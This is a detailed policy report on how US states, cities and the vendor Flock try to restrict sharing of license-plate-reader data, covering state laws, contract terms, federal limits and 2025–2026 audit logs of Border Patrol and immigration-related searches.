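# Enforcing use restrictions on AI-derived data in shared networks: evidence from license-plate-reader audits and its bearing on frontier-model usage policies

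## How plate-reader data is made, shared and restricted

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera system whose software reads the plates of passing vehicles and stores each reading with its time and place. The technology began in the United Kingdom in the mid-1970s to aid terrorism investigations, and police across the United States now use it widely. A single camera shows only that a car went by, but police who link many cameras can reconstruct a vehicle's movements over days or weeks, according to *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center (Seets, 2026).

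US agencies pool these records through networks run by private vendors, so a sheriff's office can find a record of a car that passed a camera a thousand miles away. Some states and cities allow this only on conditions, such as bans on using their records for immigration enforcement or releasing them to agencies outside the state. These are downstream-use restrictions, which limit what people may do with data or AI output after someone other than its first holder obtains it. The companies that build the most capable AI models write similar rules into their usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model or its outputs. Plate readers offer unusually good evidence on whether people follow such rules, because the networks log searches, and researchers, journalists and public auditors obtained many of the logs in 2025 and 2026.

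### One car, one camera

When a vehicle passes a roadside camera made by Flock Safety, the largest US vendor, which started in 2017, the camera photographs it and a machine-learning model turns the photograph into text: the plate characters, the issuing state, the vehicle's make and color, and visible marks such as a roof rack, bumper sticker or broken window. Flock stores the text in a central database, and the record of one vehicle passing one camera is called a plate read. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study of the system in one state by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, reports that police search this text and can do so without a plate number. For example, an officer can search for gray pickups with roof racks near a certain corner on a certain night.

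Flock attaches a confidence score to each read. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026), the company's chief executive, describes how reads lead to alerts. The system compares the plate and issuing state with a "hot list" of plates wanted by police, which may belong to stolen cars or missing people. It filters out low-confidence reads, so they never reach officers as alerts. If a plate matches an entry, nearby officers receive an alert, and Flock expects them to confirm the plate by sight before they stop anyone.

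A read that matches nothing still stays in the database until the agency's retention period ends. Almost all reads are of this kind, because the cameras photograph every passing vehicle and the police are looking for very few of them. Most disputes over sharing concern these stored reads rather than alerts.

### Why a read can be wrong

A plate read is a model's best guess about a photograph. Langley says people report fewer than 9 errors per million alerts, but the Roseville Police Department in California reported that 1,011 of 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles (71 percent) were misreads.

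Langley's number covers only the errors that somebody reported, and an officer who sees that the software misread a letter may well drive on without reporting it. Roseville's is the share of misreads among all its alerts of that type. Flock does not dispute that Roseville had trouble, but it told Carscoops (2026), a car news site, that the city had asked for cameras higher up and farther from traffic than the company recommends, and was using older hardware. The 71 percent is therefore probably a bad case, but it is still much better evidence than a count of reported errors.

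Because wanted cars are rare, even an accurate reader can produce a high share of false alerts. Suppose 1 in 100,000 cars passing on a road is on the hot list, and the software catches every one. If it also misreads 2.4 innocent plates in every 100,000 as listed ones, 71 percent of its alerts (2.4 out of 3.4) will be false, even though it is right about the great majority of cars. Roseville's police say that their misread rate applies to alerts and not to manual searches, and that officers' checks kept any misread from leading to enforcement. An officer who gets an alert can check the car itself, but someone who searches last week's reads can check the text only against the stored picture.

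Even when a camera reads a plate correctly, the hot list may be out of date. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Inspector General examined August and September 2025 in *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026) and found plates that stayed on a hot list after the owners had recovered their cars, so officers were in some cases pulling over the lawful owner. Citing the review, the technology news site 404 Media reported that Los Angeles police generally treat a stop after a hot-list match as high-risk, so an out-of-date entry can put a driver in danger.

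In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, detained a car reviewer after two alerts on the plate of the car he was driving. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing over plate readers, lists the case as a misread. But police told FOX 9 that whoever recorded the stolen plate in California had entered it in the FBI's national crime database with some of its numbers missing (*Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*).

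*Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (2026) tested newer ways of recovering plates from images taken at steep angles, including generative models that fill in what the camera could not see. Such a model can produce a clear, plausible but wrong plate, which would link an unrelated person to a place. The paper recommends treating restored plates as leads that need corroboration, and requiring a lawful purpose, retention limits, access control and logs for any such system. These requirements closely resemble those that cities have been trying to impose on police networks.

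### Who owns, hosts and searches

The town whose police department put up the camera owns the read of the pickup. The town's cameras and stored reads make up its network, which it can keep to itself or open to others. Flock hosts the data and runs the search software. Towns lease the cameras, according to ASIS International, a trade body for security professionals, but Langley maintains that customers own the data and decide who sees it. That ownership is limited. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian oversight body in California, pointed out that Flock's contract with the city gives the company a perpetual license to keep anonymized derivatives of the data after the contract ends.

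The person searching a town's plate data may be the town's own detective or an officer from an outside agency to which the town has given access. That person may be searching at the request of another agency that has no access of its own. The town's rules are supposed to bind all of them, including the outside agencies, which did not write the rules. A commenter on the blog post *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier on Security, 2026) asked which policies apply when the agency that collected the data has stricter policies than the agency using it.

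Shops, malls and neighborhood associations also lease Flock cameras, and many automatically share their reads with the police. Flock says this sharing goes only one way and that private customers cannot search police data.

Flock told Axios that it had more than 120,000 cameras in August 2026 (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, reported a similar number in *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026). It counted 123,638 cameras in service in a file of device records that a security researcher had copied from Flock's mapping system in December 2025. The Washington researchers were still repeating the company's earlier figure of 80,000 in October 2025, which suggests that the public numbers had lagged well behind the number of cameras installed. About 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 police agencies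 are Flock customers, by ASIS International's count.

Flock's main competitors are Motorola Solutions, which owns the older Vigilant system, and Axon, best known for Tasers and body cameras, which took over Denver's plate readers after the city dropped Flock in February 2026. Genetec and Leonardo also sell readers to police. Flock accounted for 82 percent of the 133,607 plate readers on a volunteer map that SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) used in August. The map is probably incomplete because vendors do not publish camera locations, but the proportion helps explain why most of the evidence on data sharing comes from Flock's logs.

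### Three kinds of restriction

Restrictions on plate reads limit who may receive them, what they may be used for, or how long they may be kept. Many laws and policies combine all three, but each type of restriction depends on different conditions to work.

A recipient rule limits which agencies may have the data. It might exclude federal agencies, for example, or anyone outside the state. Software can enforce much of this because each login is tied to an agency. In its settings, the data's owner can share with no one, with named agencies, with agencies within a certain radius, or with all participating agencies in the state or the country.

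A purpose rule, which permits some uses and forbids others, is needed because the same agency can have good and bad reasons to search. A sheriff's office looking for a kidnapper may also be helping to deport someone. Purpose rules also bind an agency's own officers. In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, an internal investigation found that an officer had used the system more than 40 times to track a former domestic partner. Flock announced in August 2026 that owners would be able to choose the offenses for which outsiders may search, so a city could allow searches for stolen vehicles and block those for immigration enforcement. Because no setting detects a motive, the filter can act only on the offense that the searcher declares.

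A retention rule sets a deletion date. Flock's default was 30 days until August 2026, when the company cut it to seven, though existing customers keep the period they had already approved. Langley justifies the cut by saying that over 90 percent of searches without a full plate happen within a week. The ACLU (2026), the civil-liberties organization, recommends 48 hours. It objects more sharply to "Evidence Mode", a new Flock feature that preserves data for an active case past the deletion date. If the feature keeps only the hits that police judge to be evidence, the ACLU sees a possible improvement, but if it keeps everything a search touches, it could defeat the purpose of the deletion date. Deletion is the easiest of the three to automate and, for reads that nobody has searched, the most complete protection against misuse. But it doesn't remove copies. Each agency decides how long to keep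 its search results, so a read can be deleted from the owner's network and remain in another agency's case file.

### Three routes to restricted data

An outside agency can access restricted reads in three ways, which the reports on Flock call the front door, the back door and the side door.

In direct sharing, which Flock calls 1:1 sharing, one network owner grants access to one named agency. In July 2025, the police department of Arlington, Washington, had the US Border Patrol on its sharing list, among hundreds of other agencies. Whether or not the department should have granted that access, anyone who read the list could have seen it.

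Unapproved access means searches by an agency that the network's owner did not knowingly admit. According to the Berkeley board, police in Mountain View, California, discovered in early 2026 that Flock had switched on a nationwide setting without telling them, and that federal agencies including the Air Force could reach the city's reads in violation of state law. The definition includes "knowingly" because an owner can also open its network by ticking a box whose effect it does not understand. The outside agency can search the network in either case, and the log may not show which one happened.

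In an on-behalf search, an authorized user looks something up for an agency that has no access of its own. For example, an immigration agent calls a local detective, who runs the plate and reports the result. In May 2025 journalists revealed that local police around the country were doing this for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The practice came to light only because the officers had typed "ICE" or "illegal immigration" as the reason for the search. A rule about who may receive the data can't prevent such searches if it is enforced only through sharing settings, because the login belongs to an agency that the data's owner has admitted.

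### What it takes for a restriction to survive

A rule against immigration use can fail at any of several steps, even if the others work as intended. Legislators or a city attorney have to write it so that it covers outside agencies as well as the town's own police. An administrator has to match the network's settings to it. Searchers have to state a reason, and the software has to record that reason with the searcher's name. Somebody then has to read the log and recognize a forbidden search, and a person with power over the searcher has to act. By then the searcher has already seen where the car was and may have saved a copy.

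A restriction has survived when nobody obtained or used the data in violation of it and the available records would have revealed any violation. A breach is therefore a failure of the restriction even if an audit catches it. A log that shows no violations is evidence only against the kinds of violation it could record. The 2025 logs that the Washington researchers examined from the police department in Olympia, Washington, contained no Border Patrol searches. This is good evidence against direct sharing and unapproved access, because a Border Patrol user would have appeared there under the agency's name. It is little evidence against on-behalf searches, which appear under the name of the local officer who ran them and look like any other search unless that officer typed the real reason.

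## Writing the restriction into law and contract

A state legislature can regulate its own police and, with more difficulty, the company that hosts their data. It has little power over a sheriff in another state and almost none over a federal agent. The main state laws deal with this problem differently. California keeps plate reads inside the state, while Illinois allows them to be shared outside it in exchange for a written promise. Virginia and Washington allow searches only for listed reasons.

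### California: a closed list of recipients

Senate Bill 34, in force since January 2016, forbids a public agency to "sell, share, or transfer" plate-reader information except to another public agency (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1798.90.55*). The law defines a public agency as the state, its cities and counties, and their subdivisions. In its *California Automated License Plate Reader Data Guidance* (2023), the California Department of Justice therefore told police that they may not share plate reads with federal agencies or with police in any other state. The same restriction applies to data they access through a vendor's pooled database.

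This rule applies whatever the reason for a search, so it shuts out a Reno detective looking for a murderer as well as an immigration agent. That is a real drawback for police near the state line, but it makes the rule easy to check, since an administrator only has to review the list of agencies with access and remove those from outside the state.

The rule is weaker against searches run on another agency's behalf, since a Los Angeles officer is entitled to search and breaks the rule only by passing on the results. According to The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE*, a log from the spring of 2025 showed police in Southern California running more than 100 searches in about a month for ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The reporters identified these searches from the reasons officers had typed. The Riverside County sheriff's office replied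 that four of its searches, labeled "hsinvest", were for narcotics cases and involved no federal agency. The count may therefore include some searches that were not for federal agencies, and it misses any for which officers typed a vaguer reason.

### Illinois: a promise from the recipient

The Illinois General Assembly's *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions*, in force since January 2024, applies to any "ALPR user", meaning any person or entity that owns or operates a reader. ALPR users may not share reads with a state or local jurisdiction to enforce a law that interferes with lawful reproductive or other health care, or one that permits police to detain or investigate people over their immigration status. Before sharing reads with police outside Illinois for any reason, they must get a written declaration from those police that they will not use the data for either purpose.

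This rule is more permissive than California's, since the Reno detective can have the data if his department signs. But the restriction then depends on purpose, and the text doesn't specify whose purpose counts. A village that opens its network to Texas police does so to catch criminals in general. If a Texas officer then searches it for a forbidden reason, the village has shared the data without having that purpose itself.

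The purpose of a search is also hard to establish. In May 2025, 404 Media revealed that a Texas agency had searched cameras across the country with the stated reason "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her life. According to Stanley (2025), in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, later obtained documents showing that his office had opened a "death investigation" and consulted prosecutors about charging her. The search included cameras in Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb whose police chief did not know his department had opted in, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data*. The Illinois law permits a welfare check on a missing woman but forbids a criminal inquiry into her abortion, and the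 records needed to distinguish them were in Texas.

The text also fails to cover federal agencies. It forbids sharing with a "state or local jurisdiction", and its definition of a law enforcement agency, which determines who must sign a declaration, covers only state and local bodies and private companies that hold detainees. Read literally, the text would require a declaration from a company that runs an immigration jail in Texas but not from ICE.

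This matters because the best-known accusation under the law concerns a federal agency. After a 2025 audit, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias said Flock had broken the law by letting CBP search Illinois cameras in a pilot program. *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025) reported that Flock disagreed with his legal conclusions. The company would have a respectable argument based on the law's wording, but it would probably have a harder time denying that it is an ALPR user, since towns lease their cameras from it.

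The stronger Illinois rule on federal immigration agents is the older Illinois Trust Act, which bars local police from collaborating with them on immigration enforcement without a court warrant. But the Act applies to police, so it does not determine what Flock may do.

Adams also found that 14 Illinois agencies with public sharing lists had opened their plate reads to 551 agencies outside the state, including federal ones such as the US Postal Inspection Service. The lists don't show how many of the 551 had signed a declaration, so the number indicates how much paperwork the law requires, not how often agencies broke the law.

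### Virginia and Washington: a list of permitted purposes

A 2025 section of the Code of Virginia, *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, lets police search plate reads when they reasonably suspect a violation of Virginia law or a local ordinance, or to find missing people or people associated with human trafficking. Police may also receive alerts about stolen cars, stolen plates and people with outstanding warrants. The section does not mention immigration or abortion, but it excludes searches based only on unlawful presence in the country, a violation of Texas abortion law or a burglary in Maryland, because none of these violates Virginia law.

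One weakness is that the law does not specify what kind of warrant may trigger an alert. Immigration officers issue administrative warrants that no judge has signed, and the FBI's national crime database contains many of them. Washington's law avoids the problem by requiring a felony or gross misdemeanor warrant.

Virginia also tries to keep the restriction in force after data is shared. An agency may let another law enforcement agency search its reads, but the recipient must then follow all the same rules and may not put the data in any database run by another state, the federal government or a private company. In practice, the law can bind only other Virginia agencies in this way, because its definition of a law enforcement agency depends on who counts as an officer under Virginia law.

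Washington already had a general rule in the Keep Washington Working Act of 2019, which restricts what state and local police may do to help with civil immigration enforcement. Among other things, it bars them from giving immigration authorities nonpublic personal information in noncriminal matters unless the law requires it. Its drafters had in mind officers and jailers who hand over information, and did not address the settings of a shared database, which may let a federal agent search it without asking anyone. According to the Association of Washington Cities' *Automated license plate reader bill passes, takes effect immediately* (2026), the main concern before the 2026 session was that immigration agencies could get local plate data in violation of the 2019 act.

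The legislature responded with a dedicated plate-reader law, Senate Bill 6002, which Governor Bob Ferguson signed on March 30, 2026, and which took effect that day. The Washington State Legislature's *Automated License Plate Reader Systems* (2026) makes all use of the readers by state and local agencies unlawful except for listed purposes. The purposes listed for police are much like Virginia's, but limited to more serious crimes. A separate clause bans using the readers for immigration enforcement, investigations of protected health care and the monitoring of constitutionally protected activity. Most of that would already be unlawful, because none of it is on the list, but the clause means that an officer who reads only the ban will still know these uses are prohibited.

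Washington's law is unusual in what it requires of vendors. They must supply technical controls that keep out unauthorized agencies, including federal civil immigration enforcement. They must set sharing to off by default, and they may not push an update that changes sharing permissions without the agency's knowledge or consent. According to the Berkeley board, Flock switched on a nationwide setting for Mountain View's cameras without telling the city's police. That would have been a violation by the vendor under Washington's law, but California had no such rule at the time.

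Two clauses of Washington's law are hard to reconcile. One forbids an agency to share data or permit access to it "except as required in a judicial proceeding". The next lets the agency give other authorized state and local agencies direct access to its system. *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (Goldstein-Street, 2026) summarizes the law as a ban on all sharing outside court, which would seem to leave the second clause without a purpose. If the second clause does permit direct access, a Spokane detective may search Tacoma's camera data herself, but it is unclear whether Tacoma may email her the result.

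The states also differ on cameras owned by shops and neighborhood associations. Washington police need a warrant to obtain privately held reads. Illinois law treats a private camera like a police one to the extent that its owner shares the data with police. Virginia exempts systems that private entities use for purposes other than criminal justice, but it is unclear how that exemption applies to a mall that automatically sends its reads to the police.

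### Missouri's order and Wyoming's bill

Missouri governor Mike Kehoe set minimum standards for plate readers by executive order, without the legislature. Executive Order 26-18 of September 16, 2026, covers state agencies and local police who receive state money, according to the Missouri Governor's Office's *Governor Kehoe Signs Executive Order Establishing Safeguards on Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). These agencies may use plate readers only for legitimate criminal-justice and lifesaving purposes, and vendors may not sell, share or commercialize Missouri's data. The order only encourages other local agencies to comply, where their existing contracts and the law allow.

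The standards in the governor's announcement do not bar sharing with other states or mention immigration. The announcement also doesn't settle whether civil immigration enforcement counts as criminal justice, so a police chief who wanted to help ICE could argue that it does. It is also unclear how much of the follow-up guidance is compulsory. Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, described monthly audits as a requirement for Missouri's police departments, whereas Benchaabane (2026), in *Mo. Governor Unveils New Safeguards for Police License Plate Cameras*, called them recommendations. Kehoe wants legislators to turn the restrictions into law, with serious consequences for people who break them.

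Wyoming legislators have been considering a much stricter law. Under the proposal Lartey described in October, cameras could record only the plate, and police would have to delete each read within three minutes unless it was relevant to an active investigation or a violation of the law. Senator Chris Rothfuss called it the most restrictive bill in the country. An earlier bill, the Wyoming Legislature's *Biometric data and license plate readers*, would have barred governments in the state from using plate readers to identify vehicles at all, but it failed to win introduction in February 2026. A select committee is now sponsoring a bill for the newer proposal, according to *Lawmakers aim to protect privacy, limit license plate readers like Flock cameras* (Hall, 2026).

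If the three-minute limit survives, Wyoming will hardly need rules about who may receive the data and for what purposes. A Texas deputy who searches two days later will find nothing, whatever his reason. Police will still get alerts for stolen cars, but they will no longer be able to look up who drove past a crime scene before anyone reported the crime, which is a large part of what they pay for.

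### Who can act on a violation

The measures already in force differ as much in who can enforce them as in what they forbid.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What counts as a violation | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 34 | State and local agencies; anyone who runs or uses a reader must also have a privacy policy | Any transfer outside California's state and local government | People harmed can sue whoever knowingly caused the harm |
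| Illinois, 2023 law | Whoever owns or operates a reader | Sharing for a forbidden purpose, or with out-of-state police who have not signed | No penalty and no right to sue in the text |
| Virginia, 2025 law | Police, including those who receive data; vendors through certification and contract | Any search off the list; any transfer to an outside database | Prosecutors, for a misdemeanor; courts exclude the evidence |
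| Washington, SB 6002 | State and local agencies; vendors | Any use off the list; any access by an unauthorized agency | Prosecutors, for a gross misdemeanor; injured people; the attorney general, against vendors |
| Missouri, Order 26-18 | State agencies and state-funded local police; vendors | Use without a legitimate purpose; sale or sharing by vendors | Disciplinary bodies, with referral to prosecutors where appropriate |

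San Jose fired an officer who, the police said, had searched plate-reader data for a woman on behalf of the cousin she accused of domestic violence. Lartey reports that prosecutors did not charge him, at least in part because California's law on unauthorized searches does not cover that data. In March 2026, Oregon let residents sue vendors who sell or misuse plate-reader data, according to Nanguneri (2026), in *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*.

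Virginia and Washington also keep wrongly obtained reads out of evidence. This should discourage a detective seeking a conviction in state court, but it will not discourage an immigration agent, because deportation cases go before federal immigration judges, who do not follow state rules of evidence.

### What the vendor's contract permits

In states without a plate-reader law, the only restrictions on the data may be the police department's own policy and its contract with the vendor. Where there is a law, the contract still determines what the vendor may do on matters the law leaves open.

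The ACLU of Massachusetts requested records from more than 80 of the state's police departments and found that Flock's default agreement, as quoted by Stanley, gives the company a "worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free" license to "disclose the Agency Data… for investigative purposes". The ACLU interprets this as allowing Flock to pass plate reads to federal and local agencies even if the department has restricted access to its own officers. Boston's police had negotiated a change to the agreement, but departments that signed the standard form are presumably bound by the clause.

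Langley replies that customers own and control the data. In his August 2026 post he conceded that some of the contract's language had "confused the public" and promised to publish a section-by-section explanation in plain English the following week.

Langley's point about ownership does not answer the ACLU. A city can own its plate reads and still have given Flock permission to disclose them, just as a landowner who grants a neighbor a permanent right of way still owns the land. If the signed agreement contains that license, a plain-English guide on a website does not normally remove it, and the city needs an amendment. The ACLU's finding concerns what the contract allows, and is not evidence that Flock has used this clause to override a department's settings. The federal pilots of 2025 show that the company was willing to give border agents access to local cameras, but they do not show which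 contract term, if any, it relied on.

A statute can override a contract that permits sharing. Washington, for example, forbids vendors to give any unauthorized agency access to the data. Virginia's law sets some of the contract's terms. Police there must buy from vendors who certify that they will share data only at the agency's request and for purposes the law allows. The contract must state that the data is the agency's property, and the vendor must tell the agency immediately if it receives a subpoena or warrant for the data, unless the law forbids telling. Even small police departments in Virginia therefore get protections that Boston had to negotiate.

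### Why a contract seldom binds the searcher

Even a well-drafted contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. If a city and Flock agree that nobody will use the city's license-plate reads for immigration enforcement, Flock can be liable for breaking that agreement. But a sheriff's office in another state has not agreed to anything, so the city cannot sue it for breach of contract.

Shared networks constantly run into this problem because of how their contracts are arranged. Each police department signs with Flock, but the departments usually do not sign with one another, so they share data without having made contractual promises to each other.

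The vendor can put the same restriction in every customer's contract, so that the sheriff's office agrees to it too. But the sheriff's office then makes that promise to the vendor, which has to be willing to enforce it against a paying customer. The contracts can also name other customers as intended beneficiaries, which in principle allows the city to sue the sheriff's office directly. The city would still have to prove a loss, and it is hard to put a dollar figure on what a city loses when someone looks up a driver's whereabouts. The driver has suffered more, but he is not a party to any of these contracts and will usually need a statute like Washington's to sue.

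The Illinois declaration is meant to get a promise directly from the searcher, but the law requires only that the recipient make it and states no consequence for breaking it. A village would also have to collect and track hundreds of declarations to share as widely as Adams found that some agencies do.

### What federal law adds

States can refuse to help with immigration enforcement under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which the Supreme Court derives from the Constitution's division of power between the states and the federal government. In Printz v. United States (1997), the Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), it held that Congress could not forbid states to legalize sports betting. Congress therefore can't order the police of an Illinois village to run plate searches for ICE, which is why states can pass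 laws like the Illinois Trust Act and the Keep Washington Working Act.

The doctrine protects a state's refusal to help, but it does not stop a willing officer from helping or give one state control over another state's police. States also generally cannot punish federal agents for carrying out their duties, so Washington's misdemeanor probably would not apply to an ICE agent who searched plate reads as part of his job, even though its text covers "any person".

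A 1996 federal provision, 8 U.S.C. 1373, forbids state and local governments to restrict their officials from sending immigration authorities information "regarding the citizenship or immigration status" of any person. If a plate read were information of that kind, section 1373 would threaten every state rule described here, at least as those rules apply to immigration agencies.

A plate read, which records a plate, a place and a time, probably isn't "information regarding" immigration status under 8 U.S.C. § 1373, the federal law that bars states from restricting the sharing of such information with immigration authorities. In United States v. California (2019), a federal appeals court held that the provision did not cover even the home addresses and release dates of people in jail, because these are not facts about legal status. The federal government has argued for a broader reading on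 the ground that an agent needs to find someone in order to deport him. But that reading would cover almost any fact about a person, since almost any fact could help an agent find him. Several federal trial judges also held in 2018 that section 1373 is unconstitutional, because it tells state legislatures what laws they may not pass. So a state can most likely stop a detective from sending ICE a plate read. If the detective adds a note that the driver is undocumented, the argument that section 1373 protects the note is much stronger.

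Subpoenas are a more serious gap. A federal grand jury subpoena or a search warrant overrides a contrary state law, and states have mostly written their rules to accommodate court process. Immigration officers can also issue administrative subpoenas without going to a judge, but these are weaker because the recipient can decline to comply until a federal court orders it to. Virginia allows disclosure under a court order or a "court-issued" subpoena, and Washington allows it where a judicial proceeding requires it, so an administrative subpoena alone satisfies neither. California's guidance directs agencies to consider all applicable privileges and exemptions when they receive compulsory process, but does not cover what to do if none applies.

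A federal agent can instead serve the subpoena on the vendor, Flock, whose system holds the data. Flock cannot refuse under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which protects states and their subdivisions but not private companies. It may also have less reason than the city to spend money fighting the subpoena. Virginia's duty to notify matters because without it, a city might never learn that there was a subpoena to contest.

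### An Illinois read, a Texas search and a federal agent

Suppose a camera in a village outside Chicago reads a car's plate one evening. Two days later a sheriff's deputy in Texas searches for the plate and finds the record. That afternoon the deputy tells an immigration agent where the car had been.

Before the deputy could search, the village had to open its network to the sheriff's office. Illinois law binds the village at this step, and arguably binds Flock as owner of the camera. The village needed a signed declaration from the sheriff's office first. If it opened the network without one, it broke the law, whatever the deputy later did with the access. The deputy had done nothing wrong at that point. The law sets no penalty, however, and the driver can't sue under it.

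Illinois law probably does not apply to the deputy when he searches, because Illinois courts presume that the state's statutes do not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly said so. The deputy is subject to his own department's policy and to Texas law, and his department is subject to its contract with Flock and to the declaration, if it signed one. Texas law is unlikely to help the village, because since 2017 it has forbidden local agencies to stop their officers from assisting federal immigration agents. A sheriff who disciplined the deputy for breaking a promise to Illinois might face legal action from the Texas attorney general.

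The deputy's call to the agent is the use that the Illinois legislature most wanted to prevent, but by this point very little prohibits it. The Trust Act would have stopped the village's own officers from running the plate for the agent, but it does not bind a Texas deputy. The declaration may not cover the call either, because the sheriff's office promises only not to use the data in a way that violates the ban on sharing, and that ban concerns sharing with state or local jurisdictions. A court might read the promise more broadly, given its obvious purpose, but a careful village attorney would not rely on this and would write a longer declaration that named federal agencies and forbade passing the data on.

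The agent has made no agreement with anyone and is bound only by federal law. He did not need a subpoena or section 1373, because the deputy volunteered the information.

The result would be different if the camera were in another state. A California city would have broken the law by opening its network to any Texas agency, with or without a declaration. In Washington, Flock would have had to keep the sharing off and block the deputy's login, and both the driver and the state's attorney general could sue if it failed to. In Wyoming, under the bill as Lartey described it, there would have been no read to find. But if the deputy got the read anyway and passed it on, no state law would stop the agent from using it.

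## Setting who can search the data

The Texas deputy could find the Illinois car only because the village's settings allowed his department to search its data. These settings apply before anyone runs a search, so a town that sets them correctly has less need to trust outside officers. But logs released in 2025 and 2026 in Washington State, Illinois, California and Texas showed outside agencies searching networks whose owners believed they had blocked them.

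### From one network to the whole country

By default, only the agency that paid for a set of Flock cameras can search their data, according to a letter that Wyden (2025), a US senator from Oregon, sent the company after questioning it about its practices.

An administrator can widen access to the data in steps, from direct sharing to a chosen radius, such as 10 miles, and then to the whole state or country through what Flock calls a lookup. The administrator can later withdraw any of these permissions, according to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025).

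Direct sharing requires the administrator to approve each agency by name, whereas a lookup requires approval only of the group. The group's members change, so a sheriff's office that joins next month can search the town's reads without anyone in the town hearing about it.

Flock says that national lookup accepts only a complete plate number, so the Texas deputy can't use it to find every gray pickup near a Chicago clinic. He can still see where a particular car has been, which is enough for an agent who already knows whom he wants to find.

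Flock records each search in the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered, even if the car never passed them. One national search can therefore produce thousands of log entries, so a million outside searches in a town's log do not mean that a million of its drivers were looked up.

Until August 2025, Flock's software had no separate permissions for federal users. Langley (2025) acknowledged this in *Ensuring Local Compliance* and announced a distinct "Federal" category, which would appear on sharing requests and in logs. He also said that Flock would no longer include federal users in statewide or national lookup. A town can still give a federal agency access, but only through direct sharing.

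### Why departments open their networks

An administrator turns on national lookup by checking a single box, according to Flock documentation cited by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights. Agencies that check the box can search each other's data. Michael Eterno, the police chief of Mount Prospect, Illinois, said his department did not know when it checked the box that anyone who did so "had access to everybody else who clicked that same box" (Daily Herald, *Mount Prospect renews contract with controversial license plate camera reader outfit*).

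Flock lets an agency search nationally only if the agency also shares its own cameras nationally. In August 2025 it told Wyden's office that 75 percent of its police customers had enrolled.

This exchange greatly helps almost any single department. One with 30 cameras gives up exclusive control of them and can then search tens of thousands. Its detectives benefit at once, while the harm falls on local drivers, most of whom will never learn that a stranger looked them up. If the department leaves, it loses access to the whole pool, while the pool loses only 30 cameras. It would then have to arrange thousands of separate direct shares to get similar reach. *Atlanta surveillance is more vast than you think* (2026), an ACLU of Georgia opinion piece in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, calls the exchange a "quid pro quo" that rewards maximum sharing.

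The 75 percent figure doesn't reflect that incentive alone. Wyden suggests that enrollment was also high because Flock had assured its customers that the Department of Homeland Security had no access. Flock later admitted to his office that this was wrong.

Some departments also want wide sharing because they find it useful. The sheriff's office in Coweta County, Georgia, ran 6,700 searches in June that reached Texas cameras, more than any other out-of-state agency. It told the Texas Tribune that its investigators search nationally when they don't know enough to narrow the area. In Evansville, Indiana, reporters showed that police from Florida and Texas had searched local cameras for immigration cases. The sheriff and the police chief both declined to restrict outside access, citing crime that crosses jurisdictions, according to local coverage quoted in *Giannoulias* (Miller, 2025), a post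 on the Illinois news site Capitol Fax. The officials knew what they were sharing and chose to continue, so Evansville is not a case of a restriction failing.

### What Washington's logs recorded

In July 2025 the University of Washington Center for Human Rights asked 48 police agencies in the state for their sharing lists, logs of their own officers' searches, and logs of outsiders' searches of their networks. The table in its October report covers 31 agencies. The researchers had network logs for 22 of them, and 17 of those logs contained searches by the US Border Patrol.

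At least eight agencies shared data directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025, including the Benton County sheriff's office and the police in Yakima, Auburn and Lakewood. Border Patrol searches also appeared in the logs of another ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized them. These searches ran from at least May 9 to August 24. Some listed reasons that suggested criminal cases, such as "narcotics trafficking", while others listed "immigration" or only "investigation".

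Renton, a suburb of Seattle, was one of the ten. Its sharing report listed 91 organizations whose networks its officers could search, but its organization log showed their searches covering as many as 6,511 networks. Most likely, the report lists only direct shares and doesn't name the networks added by a lookup. The log gives only the number of networks searched, so an administrator in Renton could not have used it to find out whose they were.

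The records did not show whether Renton had checked the national lookup box. Someone very likely had, because Flock lets an agency search nationally only if it shares nationally. That would also explain how the Border Patrol got access, since according to Wyden border agents could use national lookup too. Flock's rule doesn't establish who checked the box or whether that person understood what it did.

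Even national enrollment does not easily account for 6,511 networks, since three-quarters of the roughly 7,000 police agencies that use Flock would be about 5,250. The other networks may belong to shops and neighborhood associations, or to agencies with more than one network, but the log doesn't distinguish them.

Only the Kittitas County sheriff's office and the Mount Vernon and Olympia police had no documented exposure to the Border Patrol or to on-behalf searches. The researchers observed that all three agencies seemed to share only within Washington. Their table supports this for Mount Vernon and Olympia, but it shows that Kittitas County also shared with organizations outside the state, including the US Postal Inspection Service. The county released only one month of logs, so the lack of documented exposure there is weak evidence that none occurred.

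Limiting the sharing list to in-state agencies did not by itself prevent Border Patrol or immigration-related searches. The lists from Renton and Prosser named no agency outside Washington, yet both networks had Border Patrol searches. Lynnwood's list was also limited to the state, and its log had no Border Patrol searches but did have immigration-related searches by other police.

### Illinois and the border agency's pilot

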